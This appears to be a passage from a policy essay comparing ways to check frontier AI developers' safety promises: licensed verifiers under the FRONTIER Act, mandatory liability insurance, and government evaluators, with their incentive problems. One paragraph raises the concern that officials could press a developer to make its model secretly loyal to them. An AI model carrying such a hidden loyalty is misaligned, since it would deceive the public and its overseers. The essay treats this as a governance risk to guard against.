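Other proposals would let the government decide who is fit to audit and leave the choice among approved firms to the developer. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield calls this idea "regulatory markets". Developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to safety standards. The nonprofit Fathom has turned a similar plan by the policy analyst Dean Ball into model legislation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The firms would be called independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Supporters argue that such firms would understand AI better than legislators and could update their tests much faster than legislators can amend a law.

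The Institute for Law & AI's essay objects that developers would typically still select and pay their verifier. They could therefore still shop for the most lenient licensed firm.

Fathom answers that the government can revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails in the real world. This is a serious penalty for a firm whose only business is verification. But it deters leniency only if failures come to light, and the disasters that matter most may be so rare that a lax verifier could operate for decades without one. Officials may also hesitate to revoke a licence when there are few other verifiers. Connecticut passed a law in 2026 for a pilot with at most five IVOs. If the state licensed three and revoked one licence, the other two IVOs would have to take on the third's clients at short notice.

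A more basic difficulty for a charter is that verification is "not an audit of whether a lab lived up to its word", as a writer from Fathom explains in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. He compares it to a crash test, which a car can pass even if its maker broke every promise about how it would design the car. A company could likewise deserve its certificate and still be in breach of its charter.

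### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The main federal bill contains both kinds of check. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would require every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had done so. The developer could choose and pay the auditor but couldn't make the payment depend on the result, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The bill doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a partnership like Accenture's would count. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a redacted copy, including any material departures from the framework and the auditor's conflicts of interest.

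The biggest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules on conflicts of interest and funding.

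Two provisions in the bill would weaken a developer's influence over its verifier. The IVO would send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't read a draft and keep it from officials. The department could also order a further assessment to reproduce the findings, which comes close to a backcheck. But the bill wouldn't stop a developer from replacing an IVO it finds too strict.

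The bill would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a disaster caused by a model they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct. This protection may persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but it lowers L, the auditor's loss if somebody exposes a false pass. If half of L came from possible lawsuits, immunity would raise the 9% threshold in the earlier example to 18%.

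The licensing rules, by contrast, would give an IVO good reason to report problems. It would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer hadn't carried out. How well this works depends on the standard for adequate safeguards. The bill calls them adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which two honest verifiers could easily judge differently.

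The bill is a long way from becoming law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists only one later step, referral to two House committees. OpenAI supports the requirement for outside audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

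The sponsors are still changing the bill. The original would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas including outside auditing. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office named the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. On 19 November, Trahan released a revised summary under which stricter state laws would remain in force, but the sponsors had not released the new text ten days later, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own testing and auditing bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 has to start again.

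An early version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the law. The final version lets developers choose and pay any outside assessors they use. SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. It failed in the 2026 session.

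### Insurers with their own money at risk

The Institute for Law & AI's essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that has to pay for accidents wants to learn about faulty safeguards before they fail, so it has a reason to hire a strict auditor and take the findings seriously. After Enron, the accounting scholar Joshua Ronen similarly proposed that companies buy insurance against errors in their accounts and that the insurer choose and pay the auditor, but the idea was never widely adopted.

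An insurer may care more about safety than its client does. In the Institute for Law & AI's example of fire insurance, a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them, while an insurer that covers the whole street benefits when a fire doesn't spread.

The main objection is that an insurer's losses stop at the limit of the policy. Suppose an AI disaster would cause $100 billion of damage and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, so the expected damage is $100 million a year. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer expects to lose only $1 million a year. An audit that halved the risk would be worth $50 million a year to society but only $500,000 to the insurer. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, the insurer might buy an audit at the lowest level of assurance but would not pay for the next level up.

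One reply is to require much more cover, as the United States does for nuclear power. Each nuclear site must carry $500 million of insurance, and after a serious accident all the operators must share further costs, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Under a similar scheme for AI, OpenAI and Anthropic would each have a financial reason to want the other audited strictly. But the nuclear law caps the operators' liability at that total, so the public would still bear any losses above it.

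Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for official permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. A law requiring insurance that nobody would sell would effectively ban frontier AI development.

Insurers with money at risk won't necessarily check anything, either. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no way to verify clients' security. They learned to charge risky clients more without making them much safer. AI insurance could easily develop the same way, because insurers can't see which AI models their clients use or whether the promised controls exist.

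Insurance also suits some promises in a charter better than others. An insurer would care a lot about a broken safeguard against cyberattacks, but little about a Risk Report that appeared two months late, because the delay wouldn't produce a claim. Even if its auditor found a serious breach, the insurer could raise the premium without telling anyone about the breach.

Some of the people studying these options have a stake in the answer. The funders of AVERI, Miles Brundage's nonprofit institute, include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, which arranges insurance for AI agents, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). AVERI also accepts donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies, whereas METR refuses money from the companies' employees.

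### Government evaluators

A government evaluator doesn't need to be paid by the companies it tests. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared auditing in nine industries, mostly in the United States. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the possible harm was severe, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated, as in aviation and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. The paper therefore recommends that governments run the most sensitive tests of AI models, those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision would check security and governance, which cover most questions about a company's promises.

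Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison describes what governments do and doesn't measure how well it works. Aviation is also an awkward model because, before the two 737 MAX crashes, the US regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on its behalf.

Staffing is a problem too. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of people to audit advanced AI. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has far less.

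Politicians can also change what these bodies look for. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Trump administration renamed the American institute that June and gave it a greater role in supporting industry. If a company's charter promised to test for bias, a government evaluator under such instructions wouldn't check whether the company had done so.

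Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman worry that a president's officials could press a developer to make its model secretly loyal to them. Every US government body able to test for this belongs to the executive branch, which also decides on the developers' government contracts, export licences and antitrust cases. In 2025, four AI companies signed Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each. Officials with this much leverage could also overlook a broken promise at a company whose model the military needs, or search harder for one at a company that has annoyed the president.

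Dillingham and colleagues propose an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise legislators on science. This would give the evaluator some distance from the president, but it would still be exposed to politics, since Congress closed that office in 1995 by cutting off its funding. Tests by several governments might offer more protection, because a president can't easily silence a British institute. But Britain has its own reasons to please AI companies. In 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on using their technology in public services.

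A government institute without legal powers also has to ask for access, as the UK institute's trouble with GPT-5.5 showed. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a developer that denied its IVO the necessary records, staff or systems could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A private verifier that the developer chose and paid might therefore see more than a government evaluator that needs the developer's permission.
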